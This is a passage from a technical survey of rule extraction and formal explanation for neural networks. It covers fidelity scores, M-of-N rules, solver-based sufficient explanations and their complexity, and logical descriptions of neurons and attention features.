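The unit with a weight of −0.7 shows how little we can learn from a fidelity score. The next table compares five rules, first on all 16 inputs and then on the 13 left after removing the three that combine D with exactly two of A, B and C.

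| Rule for when the unit is on | Wrong inputs out of 16 | Fidelity on all 16 | Fidelity on the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of A, B, C and NOT D | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| At least two of A, B and C | 3 | 81% | 100% |
| A AND C | 3 | 81% | 85% |
| A AND B AND C | 3 | 81% | 77% |
| Never | 5 | 69% | 62% |

Three rules have a fidelity of 81 percent but make different mistakes. "At least two of A, B and C" wrongly predicts that the unit is on for some inputs, "A AND B AND C" wrongly predicts that it is off for some, and "A AND C" makes both kinds of mistake. The constant answer "never" reaches 69 percent because the unit is on for only 5 of the 16 inputs. A fidelity score should therefore be compared with that of the best constant answer. For example, if a network flags 1 percent of payments as fraud, the rule "never flag" has a fidelity of 99 percent.

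On the 13 inputs, "at least two of A, B and C" gives the same answers as the exact rule, so anyone who prefers short rules would choose it. If the three missing inputs later make up 30 percent of cases, its fidelity drops to 70 percent, although neither the unit nor the rule has changed. In their 2026 review *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano list this among the limitations of extracted rules and note that users may have to extract them again when the data change.

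### Rules for single layers of image classifiers

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested how well "at least M of N" rules describe neurons in each layer of a convolutional image classifier. The neurons have graded values, so the method first uses cut-offs to turn them into true-or-false atoms. The cut-off for the neuron being explained is the one that gives the most information about the network's final answer. The cut-off for each neuron that feeds into it is the one that gives the most information about the explained neuron's atom. If the connecting weight is negative, the method negates the input neuron's atom.

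The method then sorts the atoms by the size of their weights and tests every rule of the form "at least M of the first N". With 100 inputs, it tests about 5,000 rules instead of searching all 2^100 subsets. The search is guaranteed to find the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can take all combinations of values, but may miss that rule if the inputs are correlated.

The method chooses among the rules by adding the share of wrong answers to a penalty for complexity. Complexity depends on the length of the rule in DNF and ranges from 0 to 1. For the unit with −0.7, tested on all 16 inputs, a penalty factor below 0.26 selects the exact rule. A factor between 0.26 and 0.45 selects "A AND C", and a higher one selects only a single condition or a constant answer. "At least two of A, B and C" is never selected, because "A AND C" has the same fidelity and a shorter DNF.

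Odense and d'Avila Garcez first tried the method on three small networks. On data about cars, rules for the first layer agreed with the neurons 85 to 90 percent of the time, and those for the second layer more than 98 percent. CORELS, an exhaustive search program, found slightly better rules for the car data and for a dataset on bacteria, but it ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden neurons trained on DNA data.

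In the larger networks, the rules worked best for the final layer, which turns 128 or more hidden values into scores for the possible answers.

| Images | Agreement without a penalty (complexity) | Agreement with a penalty factor of 0.1 (complexity) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.024) |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% (0.7) | 98.7% (0.06) |
| Clothing | 99.3% (0.28) | 98.8% (0.06) |

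Odense and d'Avila Garcez call these figures accuracy, but the figures measure fidelity, meaning agreement with the network. Some of the rules used only 3 of the 128 hidden neurons. The table doesn't compare the rules with a constant answer. If each rule decides whether an image shows one particular digit, always answering "no" would be correct about 90 percent of the time. Agreement of 98.7 percent is still much better than that, but less impressive than it first appears.

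The earlier layers were harder to describe. For one neuron in the first layer of the clothing network, the best rule was "at least 5 of 13", which has 1,287 ANDs in DNF. Its error was probably 2.5 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for a 3-of-4 rule and 13 percent for a rule with a single condition. The paper gives these errors as 0.025, 0.043 and 0.13 percent, but its table suggests that they are fractions, not percentages. In the digit networks, the layer just before the last was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that it has many inputs that individually matter too little to appear in a rule but have a large combined effect. Towell and Shavlik described the same problem for small weights.

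Training also affected how easily neurons could be described. In a third digit network, the lower layers first learned to reproduce images without labels. Their neurons were generally easier to describe, but no rule of any complexity was accurate for the final layer. The method searches only rules that follow the order of the weights, so a different search might have found an accurate one.

These scores also apply to each layer separately, because the network itself computed the inputs to every rule. If the rules were chained from pixels to answer, their errors would accumulate. Suppose a final rule has three conditions, each computed by a separate rule that agrees with the network 90 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all three conditions are correct for only 73 percent of images. Some mistakes would not affect the final answer, but the full chain could easily agree with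 the network much less often than the individual rules do.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tested the digit rules on 1,000 images altered slightly to mislead the network. The network got all of them wrong, but when rules replaced its final layer, it got 376 right. They present this as a possible advantage, since the rules may be harder to fool. However, it also means the rules gave a different answer from the original network on at least 376 images. Their fidelity was therefore at most 62.4 percent, compared with 99.6 percent on ordinary images for the most accurate rules. A user would learn little from these rules about why the network is easy to fool.

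### Rules over hidden neurons in larger networks

*NEUROLOGIC* (ICLR 2026) describes a method that avoids long chains of rules by working with one layer that the user chooses. For each class, the method selects the neurons in that layer that are much more active for that class than for the others. It sets a cut-off for each neuron's activity, which turns the neuron into an atom (a statement that is either true or false), and derives rules from the patterns of atoms across the data. It then tries to express the atoms in terms of the original input. In a fully connected network, each atom corresponds to linear constraints on the input features.

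The demonstration used a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained to tell whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. Earlier methods, which extract rules for every layer and substitute them into one another, are hard to apply to networks of this size, so the demonstration extends the range of networks from which researchers can extract rules.

A rule can match a network's answers without showing what causes them. For example, a neuron may be more active for positive reviews without influencing the network's answer. A rule that uses this neuron could still have high fidelity, because the neuron's activity and the answer are correlated in the data. Forcing the neuron on or off would show whether the answer depends on it. The rules are also hard to read until someone finds out what their atoms mean, which requires separate evidence.

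### Four rules for breast cancer

In *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extracted rules from networks trained on two medical datasets. One contains 30 measurements for each of 569 breast tumours, and the other contains health indicators for diabetes. They fitted a decision tree to each network's answers and turned every path through the tree into a rule. They then selected the most important rules and compiled them into a new network that can only apply those rules.

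| Classifier | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Selected rules | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

These percentages are all accuracies. The paper defines fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network, and lists it among its reported measures, but gives no value for it. If the accuracies refer to the same test cases, the four breast cancer rules could agree with the network on anywhere from 86 to 98 percent of them, and the eight diabetes rules on anywhere from 50 to 96 percent.

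The way the rules were selected makes the missing figure more important. Alsowail and colleagues removed breast cancer rules one at a time, then in pairs and threes, and measured the accuracy of the rest. Removing rule 3 cut accuracy from 89 to 36 percent, but removing rules 5, 7 and 14 together raised it to 92 percent. They call these three rules harmful. The decision tree may have misrepresented the network in these rules, and removing them corrected this. But the rules may also have reproduced some of the network's mistakes, in which case removing them made the rule set more accurate but less faithful to the network. Measuring fidelity before and after the removal would show which happened.

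Alsowail and colleagues chose their final four rules using Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each rule contributes on average when added to different combinations of the others. It is unclear how many conditions the four rules contain, since one table lists 12 in total and another gives an average of six per rule, or 24 in total. The higher figure may come from counting a range such as "between 10 and 20" as two conditions.

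### How studies report fidelity and size

It is hard to say how common such gaps are. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* measures comprehensibility by the number and length of the rules and classifies 81 methods by route and technique, but does not count how many studies report fidelity or rule size. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning, 79 of them on extraction. They describe evaluation practices as varied and recommend that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy. Their recommendation suggests that many studies do not report both, but the review gives no proportion.

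A single fidelity score and rule count would not be enough to describe a method, because most methods can produce longer or shorter rule sets for the same network. *NN2Rules* deals with this by plotting fidelity against the number of rules. The complete list reaches 100 percent fidelity, and the first few rules provide most of it. For most of the datasets, a shortened list had higher fidelity than TREPAN's tree. A curve like this lets readers decide how much fidelity they would give up for a shorter list. It would be even more useful if it also showed the fidelity of always giving the same answer, and if ordinary and unusual inputs had separate curves.

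### Whether approximate rules explain the network

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects this approach for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that agrees with a network in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the rest, and that users cannot know in advance whether their case is one of those. The explanation may also rely on different information than the network does. For example, if nearly everyone over 67 in the data is retired, a rule about age can match a network that uses only retirement status. Rules that matched the network perfectly would make it unnecessary. Rudin concludes that developers should train a classifier that people can understand from the start, and she denies that this usually reduces accuracy.

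The experiments above support much of this. The rule "at least two of A, B and C" omits D, which can decide the outcome. The breast cancer study also fits Rudin's conclusion well, since it ends with a set of rules that replaces the network. Alsowail and colleagues say that this rule set cannot make a prediction outside its rules, but that guarantee does not cover the original network. They also did not compare the rules with a decision tree trained directly on the diagnoses, so it is unclear whether training a network first improved the rules.

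Exact rules exist for some networks. The complete lists in *NN2Rules* never disagree with the network, so the claim that an explanation must be partly wrong is too strong. Rudin could answer that the network is then superfluous, but it may still have been useful for finding the rules. On most of the datasets in *NN2Rules*, the network, and therefore the complete list, was more accurate than a decision tree. Towell and Shavlik's comparison with direct rule revision also suggests that the network helps in finding rules. Ciatto and colleagues report that some experts have observed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, a complete list can be too long to read, and shortening it makes it approximate.

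Another reply is that people often have to explain a network they did not choose. An auditor, for example, cannot replace a bank's network with a decision tree. Stan and colleagues recommend extraction when an organisation needs reasons for decisions without retraining its system. This is a good reason to explain existing networks, but it does not make an approximate explanation more faithful. The auditor might wrongly conclude from the rules that the network ignores a characteristic it rarely uses.

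Users can reduce the risk by running the rules and the network side by side and withholding the explanation whenever their answers differ. This takes little computation and catches every wrong output, but it does not catch wrong reasons. Suppose all four inputs of the unit with the −0.7 weight are on. The unit is on, as the rule "at least two of A, B and C" predicts. According to the rule, the unit would stay on if B were switched off, because A and C would be enough. But the sum would fall to 2.1 + 2.0 − 0.7 = 3.4, and the unit would turn off. A loan applicant who relied on such a rule could lose the loan by changing something that is unnecessary according to the rule. Preventing this requires a guarantee that covers inputs other than the applicant's own, and for large networks such guarantees can require a great deal of computation.

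## Proofs about single decisions and the cost of exact explanation

The loan applicant needed to know which circumstances had to stay the same for the decision to stand. A sufficient explanation of a network's decision on one input is a set of values from that input that guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are. The complete input is always a sufficient explanation, so researchers look for a minimal one, which no longer guarantees the decision if any one of its values is dropped.

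Logicians call such an explanation a prime implicant, an AND of atoms that implies a formula and contains no unnecessary atom. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) credits Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) with using prime implicants as explanations. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) shows how to compute them for neural networks with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The method also works for other classifiers that can be written as constraints.

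### Freeing one input at a time

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Fix every input at its actual value.
2. Free one input and ask the solver whether any values of the free inputs change the decision.
3. If none do, leave the input free. Otherwise, fix it again and keep it in the explanation.
4. Go on to the next input until each has had its turn.

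The unit has weights of 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −0.7 on A, B, C and D, and a threshold of 3.5. For the input (1, 1, 0, 0) the weighted sum is 4.0, so the unit is on.

| Input freed | Worst case | Lowest sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A off | 1.9 | keep A |
| B | B off | 2.1 | keep B |
| C | C off | 4.0 | leave C free |
| D | C off, D on | 3.3 | keep D |

The explanation is "A and B on, D off". Under the extracted rule "at least two of A, B and C", having A and B on would be enough, but the unit turns off if D is switched on. For the applicant whose four inputs were all on, the same procedure gives "A, B and C on", so this explanation does not guarantee that the applicant can safely give up B.

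One pass through the inputs is enough, because freeing more inputs can only make the decision easier to change. An input that had to stay fixed early on would still have to stay fixed at the end.

### How a solver answers the question

For a single threshold unit, setting each free input to the value that pushes the sum towards the other decision gives the worst case. This doesn't work in general for a network with hidden layers, because an input can raise the output through one neuron and lower it through another.

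The solver can instead consider the two states of each ReLU, active and inactive, separately. Once it has assumed a state for every ReLU, the remaining conditions are linear, and it can quickly determine whether any permitted input changes the decision. But 20 ReLUs have 1,048,576 combinations of states.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses branch and bound to avoid most of these combinations. This method first calculates a range for each output. In a small example by Bassan and colleagues, fixing two of three inputs keeps the score of the chosen class between 46 and 55 and the score of the other class between 15 and 22. The ranges do not overlap, which proves that the decision cannot change, and the solver does not have to split any ReLU into cases.

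Such ranges can be too wide. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(A + B), and the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5. The output is always 0.5. But if A and B vary between 0 and 1, each neuron ranges from 0 to 2, and treating the neurons separately gives an output range of −1.5 to 2.5. This range is too wide to prove that the output stays positive. The solver can then calculate tighter bounds, or split a ReLU into its two states and calculate bounds for each. It also searches for a counterexample, an input that changes the decision, because finding one settles the question immediately.

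### The complexity of checking rules

Checking a rule for all inputs requires a similar search. The solver looks for an input that satisfies the rule's condition but not its conclusion. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* classifies the difficulty of this task for several types of rule, using standard terms from complexity theory:

- A problem is in **P** if a computer can always solve it in a time that grows at most like a fixed power of the problem's size.
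- It is in **NP** if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and in **co-NP** if every "no" answer has one. Rule checking is in co-NP because a counterexample proves that a rule fails.
- It is **co-NP-hard** if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP.
- It is **co-NP-complete** if it is both in co-NP and co-NP-hard.

Nobody has found a fast method for any co-NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

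The next table lists results for two types of network. A Boolean network here is a network of threshold units whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1.

| Type of rule | Example of a condition or rule | Checking a rule, ReLU network | Checking a rule, Boolean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | "x1 is above 3 and x2 is below 5" | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Oblique | "x1 + 2 × x2 is at least 3" | co-NP-complete | same as propositional |
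| M-of-N | "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold" | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity | "raising x1 never lowers the output" | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

The proof for ReLU networks starts from a logical formula that is an AND of clauses, each an OR of three atoms or negated atoms. Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula is known to be hard. One can build a network with a neuron for each clause and an output that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also quickly decide whether these formulas can be satisfied.

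The proof for propositional rules and Boolean networks is less informative about networks, because all the difficulty comes from the condition of the rule it uses. The rule's conclusion is always false, so the rule holds only if its condition can never be true. Checking this would be hard even if the network had a single neuron. Rules whose condition is a plain AND, like most of those in the extraction studies, do not have this difficulty. The ReLU proof uses a simple condition, so its difficulty comes from the network.

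### Sets of rules

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* also covers two properties of a whole set of rules, consistency and exhaustiveness. A set is consistent if some network obeys all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. For example, a set containing only the rule "if x is at most 0, the output is 0" is consistent but not exhaustive, because it doesn't restrict the output for positive x. Adding "if x is at least 0, the output is 0" makes the set exhaustive.

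Deciding whether a set of rules is consistent, or whether it is exhaustive, is co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. Both questions are in P for monotonicity rules, but only because every constant function obeys every such rule, so a set of them is always consistent and never exhaustive.

A further theorem shows that if a finite, consistent set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules is exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network must compute a constant function. This is because each rule only confines the output to some region. Suppose a network outputs its input x whenever x is between 0 and 1. The rule "if x is between 0 and 0.1, the output is between 0 and 0.1" and nine others like it determine the output to within 0.1. More rules would narrow the range further, but no finite number would exclude every slightly different function.

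The theorem concerns the network's exact numerical output, so it limits rule extraction less than it might seem to, since the complete lists in *NN2Rules* only have to reproduce the network's decisions. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so a finite, though possibly enormous, number of linear conditions can describe exactly where its decision changes.

### A short description and a very long formula

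*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls a readable substitute a "faithful surrogate" if it matches the original classifier on every input of interest. According to the survey, the difficulty of enforcing an exact match depends strongly on the types of classifier involved. The length of an exact description also depends on the language used, and parity is an extreme example.

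The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are on. Suppose an AND in a DNF for parity left out one of the n inputs. Flipping that input would change the parity but not the AND, so the AND would be true for a combination with an even number of inputs on. Each AND must therefore mention all n inputs and covers only one combination. Half of the 2^n combinations have an odd number of inputs on, so the DNF needs 2^(n−1) ANDs, or 524,288 for 20 inputs.

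A network with 21 threshold units computes the same function. Each of the 20 hidden units receives all the inputs with a weight of 1, and their thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. If k inputs are on, the first k hidden units are active. The output unit has a threshold of 1 and receives the hidden units' outputs with weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, so its sum is 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even.

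The DNF is long more because of the language than because of the function. Ten rules of the form "if exactly M of the 20 inputs are on, the output is 1", with M = 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, cover every case where the output is 1. Sufficient explanations cannot be shortened this way. Flipping any input changes the parity, so the only sufficient explanation of any decision lists all 20 inputs.

### Why the worst case does not settle practical cases

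Co-NP-completeness means that no known method is fast for every network and every rule, but it doesn't determine how long a check takes for a particular network. The network in the hardness proof encodes a logic puzzle, and there is no obvious reason training on loans or photographs would produce one like it. Gradient training also struggles to learn the parity of many inputs, a function that lacks the merged-staircase property.

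According to De Palma and colleagues, the difficulty depends mainly on how many neurons act non-linearly. A ReLU that stays active for every permitted input is a linear function and needs no splitting. If only 10 of a network's 1,000 ReLUs can change state, the solver must consider at most 1,024 combinations.

Researchers reduce this number by letting each free input change by at most a small amount ε, instead of letting it take any value as in the original definition. This version scales to larger networks, but it can give a considerably different explanation. Suppose the inputs of the four-weight unit can take any value between 0 and 1, and the actual input is again (1, 1, 0, 0).

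| Permitted change ε | Minimal sufficient explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nothing needs to be fixed |
| 0.2 | B on, D off |
| 1 | A and B on, D off |

At ε = 0.1, the sum can't fall below 0.9 × 4.0 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 3.53, so the decision is guaranteed without fixing any inputs. At ε = 0.2, the unit stays on even if A isn't fixed, although switching A off completely would turn the unit off. A reader who didn't know ε might conclude that A is irrelevant.

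### The largest networks so far

The next table gives average times per image for some of the largest networks in this work. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The times are only roughly comparable because the computers differed.

| Study | Network | Images | ε | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | seven hidden layers of 200 neurons | handwritten digits | 0.01 | 2 minutes |
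| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 128 neurons | traffic signs | 0.01 | 2.8 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues, 2025 | 230,000 ReLUs, 17.2 million weights | small photographs | 0.063 | 7.1 hours, or 1.8 hours with a different definition |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, 2026 | five convolutional layers with shortcuts between layers | small photographs | 0.008 | 32 minutes |

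These explanations are provably sufficient, but proving that they are minimal is much harder because it requires a counterexample for every input in the explanation. De Palma and colleagues report that earlier methods could do this only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. When they ran the standard procedure on their largest digit network, it took four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The solver found no counterexamples within its limit of 60 seconds per question. It kept the pixels because it had failed to show that they could be freed, and nobody knows how many of them matter.

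Their alternative definition divides the inputs into those the solver has proved it can free, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those it cannot decide. The undecided inputs stay free while the solver tests the remaining ones, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same digit network, this took about 1.2 hours and produced 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 undecided ones. The 207 pixels are more informative than the original 452, but not all of them are necessary, since a counterexample may work only because undecided pixels changed too. In their small example with nine inputs, the standard procedure frees the eighth input, whereas the new one finds a counterexample for it.

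Boumazouza and colleagues save time by freeing many pixels at once. Showing that each pixel can be freed alone does not prove that they can all be freed together. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the four-weight unit stays on if we free A alone or B alone, but not if we free both, because C contributes only 2.0 and the threshold is 3.5. The method therefore adds up how much each freed pixel could lower the sum, and keeps the total within the unit's distance from the threshold. For (1, 1, 0, 0) that distance is 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5. Freeing C cannot lower the sum, freeing D can lower it by 0.7, and freeing A or B can lower it by much more, so only C can be freed. This calculation is exact for one unit. For a deep network it relies on linear bounds, which can overestimate these drops and keep pixels fixed that could safely be freed.

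On the largest network tested, exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main step of the paper's method freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, leaving 548 in the explanation. The paper also reports that the complete method freed only 241 on average, although its last step can only free additional pixels. The two averages may cover different sets of images.

The largest networks in both studies had also been trained to resist small changes to their inputs, which probably makes proofs easier, so ordinary networks of the same size could take longer. Even a network with 17 million weights is only about a thousandth the size of the 14-billion-weight language models in which Zhang's group measured logical terms. Belle and colleagues conclude that verification methods do not yet scale to the very deep networks common in practice.

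Two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, are faster but don't prove that their explanations are sufficient. They test samples to look for sets of inputs that are sufficient, or nearly so. Bassan and colleagues checked both methods on 100 images each of digits, traffic signs and photographs. The sets that Anchors found were sufficient for 25 percent of the digits, 17 percent of the traffic signs and 3 percent of the photographs. SIS did worse on all three. The check let the other pixels change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for the photographs, so small changes were enough to make a set fail.

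### Impossible inputs

A guarantee for all inputs also covers inputs that never occur. The explanation "A and B on, D off" includes "D off" only because of the input (1, 1, 0, 1). Suppose A means "over 40" and D means "under 25". Nobody is both, so "A and B on" is sufficient for every real applicant, and the condition on D is unnecessary.

Adding "not both A and D" to the constraints makes the solver ignore such combinations. This may shorten the explanation and never lengthens it. But if an excluded combination occurs, for example because of a database error, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Such constraints are much harder to write for images, because nobody has a formula for a realistic photograph. Limiting each pixel to small changes helps only partly, since most combinations of small changes look like random noise that a camera would be unlikely to produce.

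The guarantee also gives a rare input as much weight as a common one. An explanation may include a condition that matters for one applicant in a million, and nothing in the explanation distinguishes it from a condition that matters for half of all applicants.

### Several explanations for one decision

The input (1, 1, 1, 0) has four minimal explanations, which match the four rules that the SUBSET algorithm found for this unit. The procedure returns only one of them, and the order in which it frees the inputs determines which one. C appears in every explanation except "A and B on, D off", so someone who receives only that one might wrongly conclude that C is irrelevant. A unit that turns on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on has 184,756 minimal explanations when all 20 are on.

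Minimal explanations can also differ in length. The unit with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2 computes A OR (B AND C). If all three inputs are on, "A on" and "B and C on" are both minimal explanations. Freeing A first leads to the longer one. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) defines both minimal explanations and the shortest ones, those with the fewest values, as prime implicants. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* found that the shortest ones can be far harder to compute.

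The order matters in larger networks too. Boumazouza and colleagues compared an earlier method, VeriX+, with their own method followed by VeriX+. Both procedures aim for minimal explanations, but on a small convolutional network that recognises digits, the explanations averaged 160 pixels with VeriX+ alone and 114 with the combination. On a traffic-sign network, VeriX+ alone gave the shorter explanations, with 313 pixels compared with 333.

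### What the weights leave out

A sufficient explanation depends only on the network's outputs, so the two XOR networks from the first section have identical explanations for every input, although their hidden neurons do different things. The solver uses the hidden neurons to calculate the answer, but the explanation does not refer to them.

The explanation also holds only for the current weights. If further training changed the weight on D from −0.7 to −0.4, "A and B on" would be sufficient for (1, 1, 0, 0), because the sum could fall no lower than 3.6. The new explanation would not show which training examples caused the change, or why training had given D a negative weight.

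Researchers could compute explanations at many points during training to see when a condition such as "D off" appears or disappears. For the network with 230,000 ReLUs, explaining one photograph at 100 such points would take about 700 hours with the standard procedure. An explanation could also change between two points because the solver ran out of time on a different question, so researchers would need to check each change before attributing it to learning.

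## Logical descriptions of neurons and features inside a network

Sufficient explanations refer only to a network's inputs, but methods such as *NEUROLOGIC* use hidden neurons as atoms, so a reader also needs to know what those neurons mean. Researchers usually interpret a neuron by comparing its activity with things people have already labelled.

### Formulas that match a neuron's activity

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, start from images in which people have marked regions with labels for objects, parts, colours and scenes. They run a trained image classifier on these images and count a neuron as active wherever its value is in its top 0.5 percent. They then look for a formula, built from the labels with AND, OR and NOT, that is true in the same places. Their measure of the match is called intersection over union:

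IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (area where at least one of these holds)

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two areas do not overlap. They described one neuron as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The next table uses invented numbers, for a neuron that is active in 100 patches, to show how such a formula can improve on a single label.

| Formula | Patches where it is true | Of these, neuron active | IoU |
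|---|---|---|---|
| water | 120 | 60 | 60/160 = 0.38 |
| water OR river | 150 | 80 | 80/170 = 0.47 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 100 | 75 | 75/125 = 0.60 |

Fidelity would reward the constant answer "never active", which is right 99.5 percent of the time, whereas its IoU is 0.

There are too many formulas to try them all. With 1,000 labels and three ways of adding one (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are 9 billion ways to build a formula from three labels. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. It scores every label on its own and keeps the best few, then extends each of these by one more label in every possible way and again keeps the best few. If it keeps ten, each extension step tests about 30,000 formulas. But it misses a formula such as "person AND bicycle" if neither label scores well enough on its own to be kept in the first round.

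In a network trained to recognise scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. We would expect an increase, because a search that allows ten labels also includes every shorter formula. The final value is still low. If a formula and a neuron cover areas of equal size, an IoU of 0.099 means the formula covers only 18 percent of the neuron's active area.

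The formulas still showed that many neurons in the image network detected abstract but coherent concepts, while others responded to several unrelated ones. Mu and Andreas also examined a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its neurons often responded to particular words that happened to predict the answer in the training data, and such neurons were associated with worse performance.

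Later work changes the search and the labels. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) look for separate formulas for different ranges of a neuron's activity, since a formula for the top 0.5 percent may not fit weaker responses. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin present a search that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU, and they report that beam search misses it for 10 to 40 percent of neurons when labels overlap. They have also replaced the human labels with regions marked by a segmentation network, which allows new concepts but adds that network's mistakes. Even an optimal search can only combine the labels available, so if no label means "pointed", the best formula for a neuron that detects pointed shapes may be a list of pointed objects.

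### Image filters as atoms

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) turns parts of an image classifier into atoms and then learns rules over them. The parts are filters, sets of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position in the image to detect a pattern. The method works as follows:

1. It runs the network on the training images and records how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to each image.
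2. It gives every filter a cut-off based on the average and the spread of its responses, so each image becomes a row of zeros and ones.
3. A rule-learning program, FOLD-SE-M, derives rules with exceptions from these rows.
4. A labelling step takes the images that activate a filter most strongly, compares the active areas with marked objects, and names the filter after the objects that overlap most.

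Suppose a filter's responses have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the cut-off is 0.6 times the average plus 0.7 times the standard deviation, or 8.8. Responses of 9 and 30 then both count as "active" and 8.7 does not, even though the network's final layers would produce nearly the same output for 9 and 8.7.

The learned rules might be "a photo shows a bathroom if it has a bathtub and exception 1 does not apply" and "exception 1 applies if there is a bed and no sink". The program treats an exception as false unless a rule supports it, so it classifies a photo with a bathtub as a bathroom by default, withdraws that conclusion if there is also a bed, and restores it if there is a sink too. Conditionals about typical cases follow the same pattern, but here a program learned the exceptions from data.

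Padalkar and colleagues measured the accuracy of the rules, their fidelity to the network and their size. They also trained networks with a method that makes each class depend on a small number of filters. This made the rule sets considerably smaller without lowering accuracy or fidelity. Long rule lists are therefore partly a result of how the network was trained. The finding does not help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

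Fidelity also doesn't show whether the atoms are named correctly. Swapping the labels "bed" and "sink" throughout the rules would change neither the predictions nor the fidelity. Only the filters' overlap with marked objects supports the labels. When several filters overlap with beds, the rules number them, as in "bed1" and "bed2", and a reader cannot tell from the names why a rule includes one and not the other.

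Padalkar and Gupta extended the approach in 2025 to Vision Transformers, image networks that have no comparable filters. They added a layer, trained its neurons towards outputs of 0 or 1, and learned rules over those outputs. They reported 5.14 percent better accuracy than a standard Vision Transformer. This is a good result for a new classifier, but the rules describe the added layer rather than the network people were already using.

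### Rules for attention features

Language networks have no marked regions to compare with, so *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns of tokens, the words or parts of words that the network reads. The atoms are features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature is a pattern across many neurons.

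They study attention layers, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and describe three types of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** combine an earlier token with the current one, whatever stands between them. For example, the name of a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- **Absence rules** describe tokens that prevent this. If the city is Montreal, "speaks" does not lead to "English".
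- **Counting rules** depend on whether a word occurs more than a certain number of times, or more often than another word.

Absence rules can arise from the way attention works. The layer gives each earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose "Toronto" has a strength of 2 and three other words have a strength of 1 each, so "Toronto" gets a share of 2/5, or 0.4. If the text also contains "Montreal" with a strength of 6, the share of "Toronto" falls to 2/11, or 0.18. A feature that needs a share of at least 0.3 from "Toronto" is then inactive, even though "Toronto" is still in the text. Counting can arise the same way. If every "yes" and every "no" has equal strength and the text contains nothing else, the share of "yes" exceeds one half exactly when "yes" is the more frequent word.

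Friedman and colleagues extracted such rules automatically from GPT-2 small, an early language model. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe the activity of most features well. More than a quarter of the features had absence rules, even in the first layer, and counting rules appeared in a few examples. People usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it, but this would miss the absence rules, because someone reading texts about Toronto and Ottawa has no reason to notice that none of them mentions Montreal.

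The rules are more precise than a label such as "Canadian cities", but at 100 rules per feature, describing 10,000 features would take a million rules. Even perfect rules for every feature would leave some of the layer's activity undescribed, because the features come from the autoencoder, which only approximates that activity.

### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons often seemed to lack a single meaning. The best-known example of these "polysemantic" neurons is one in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

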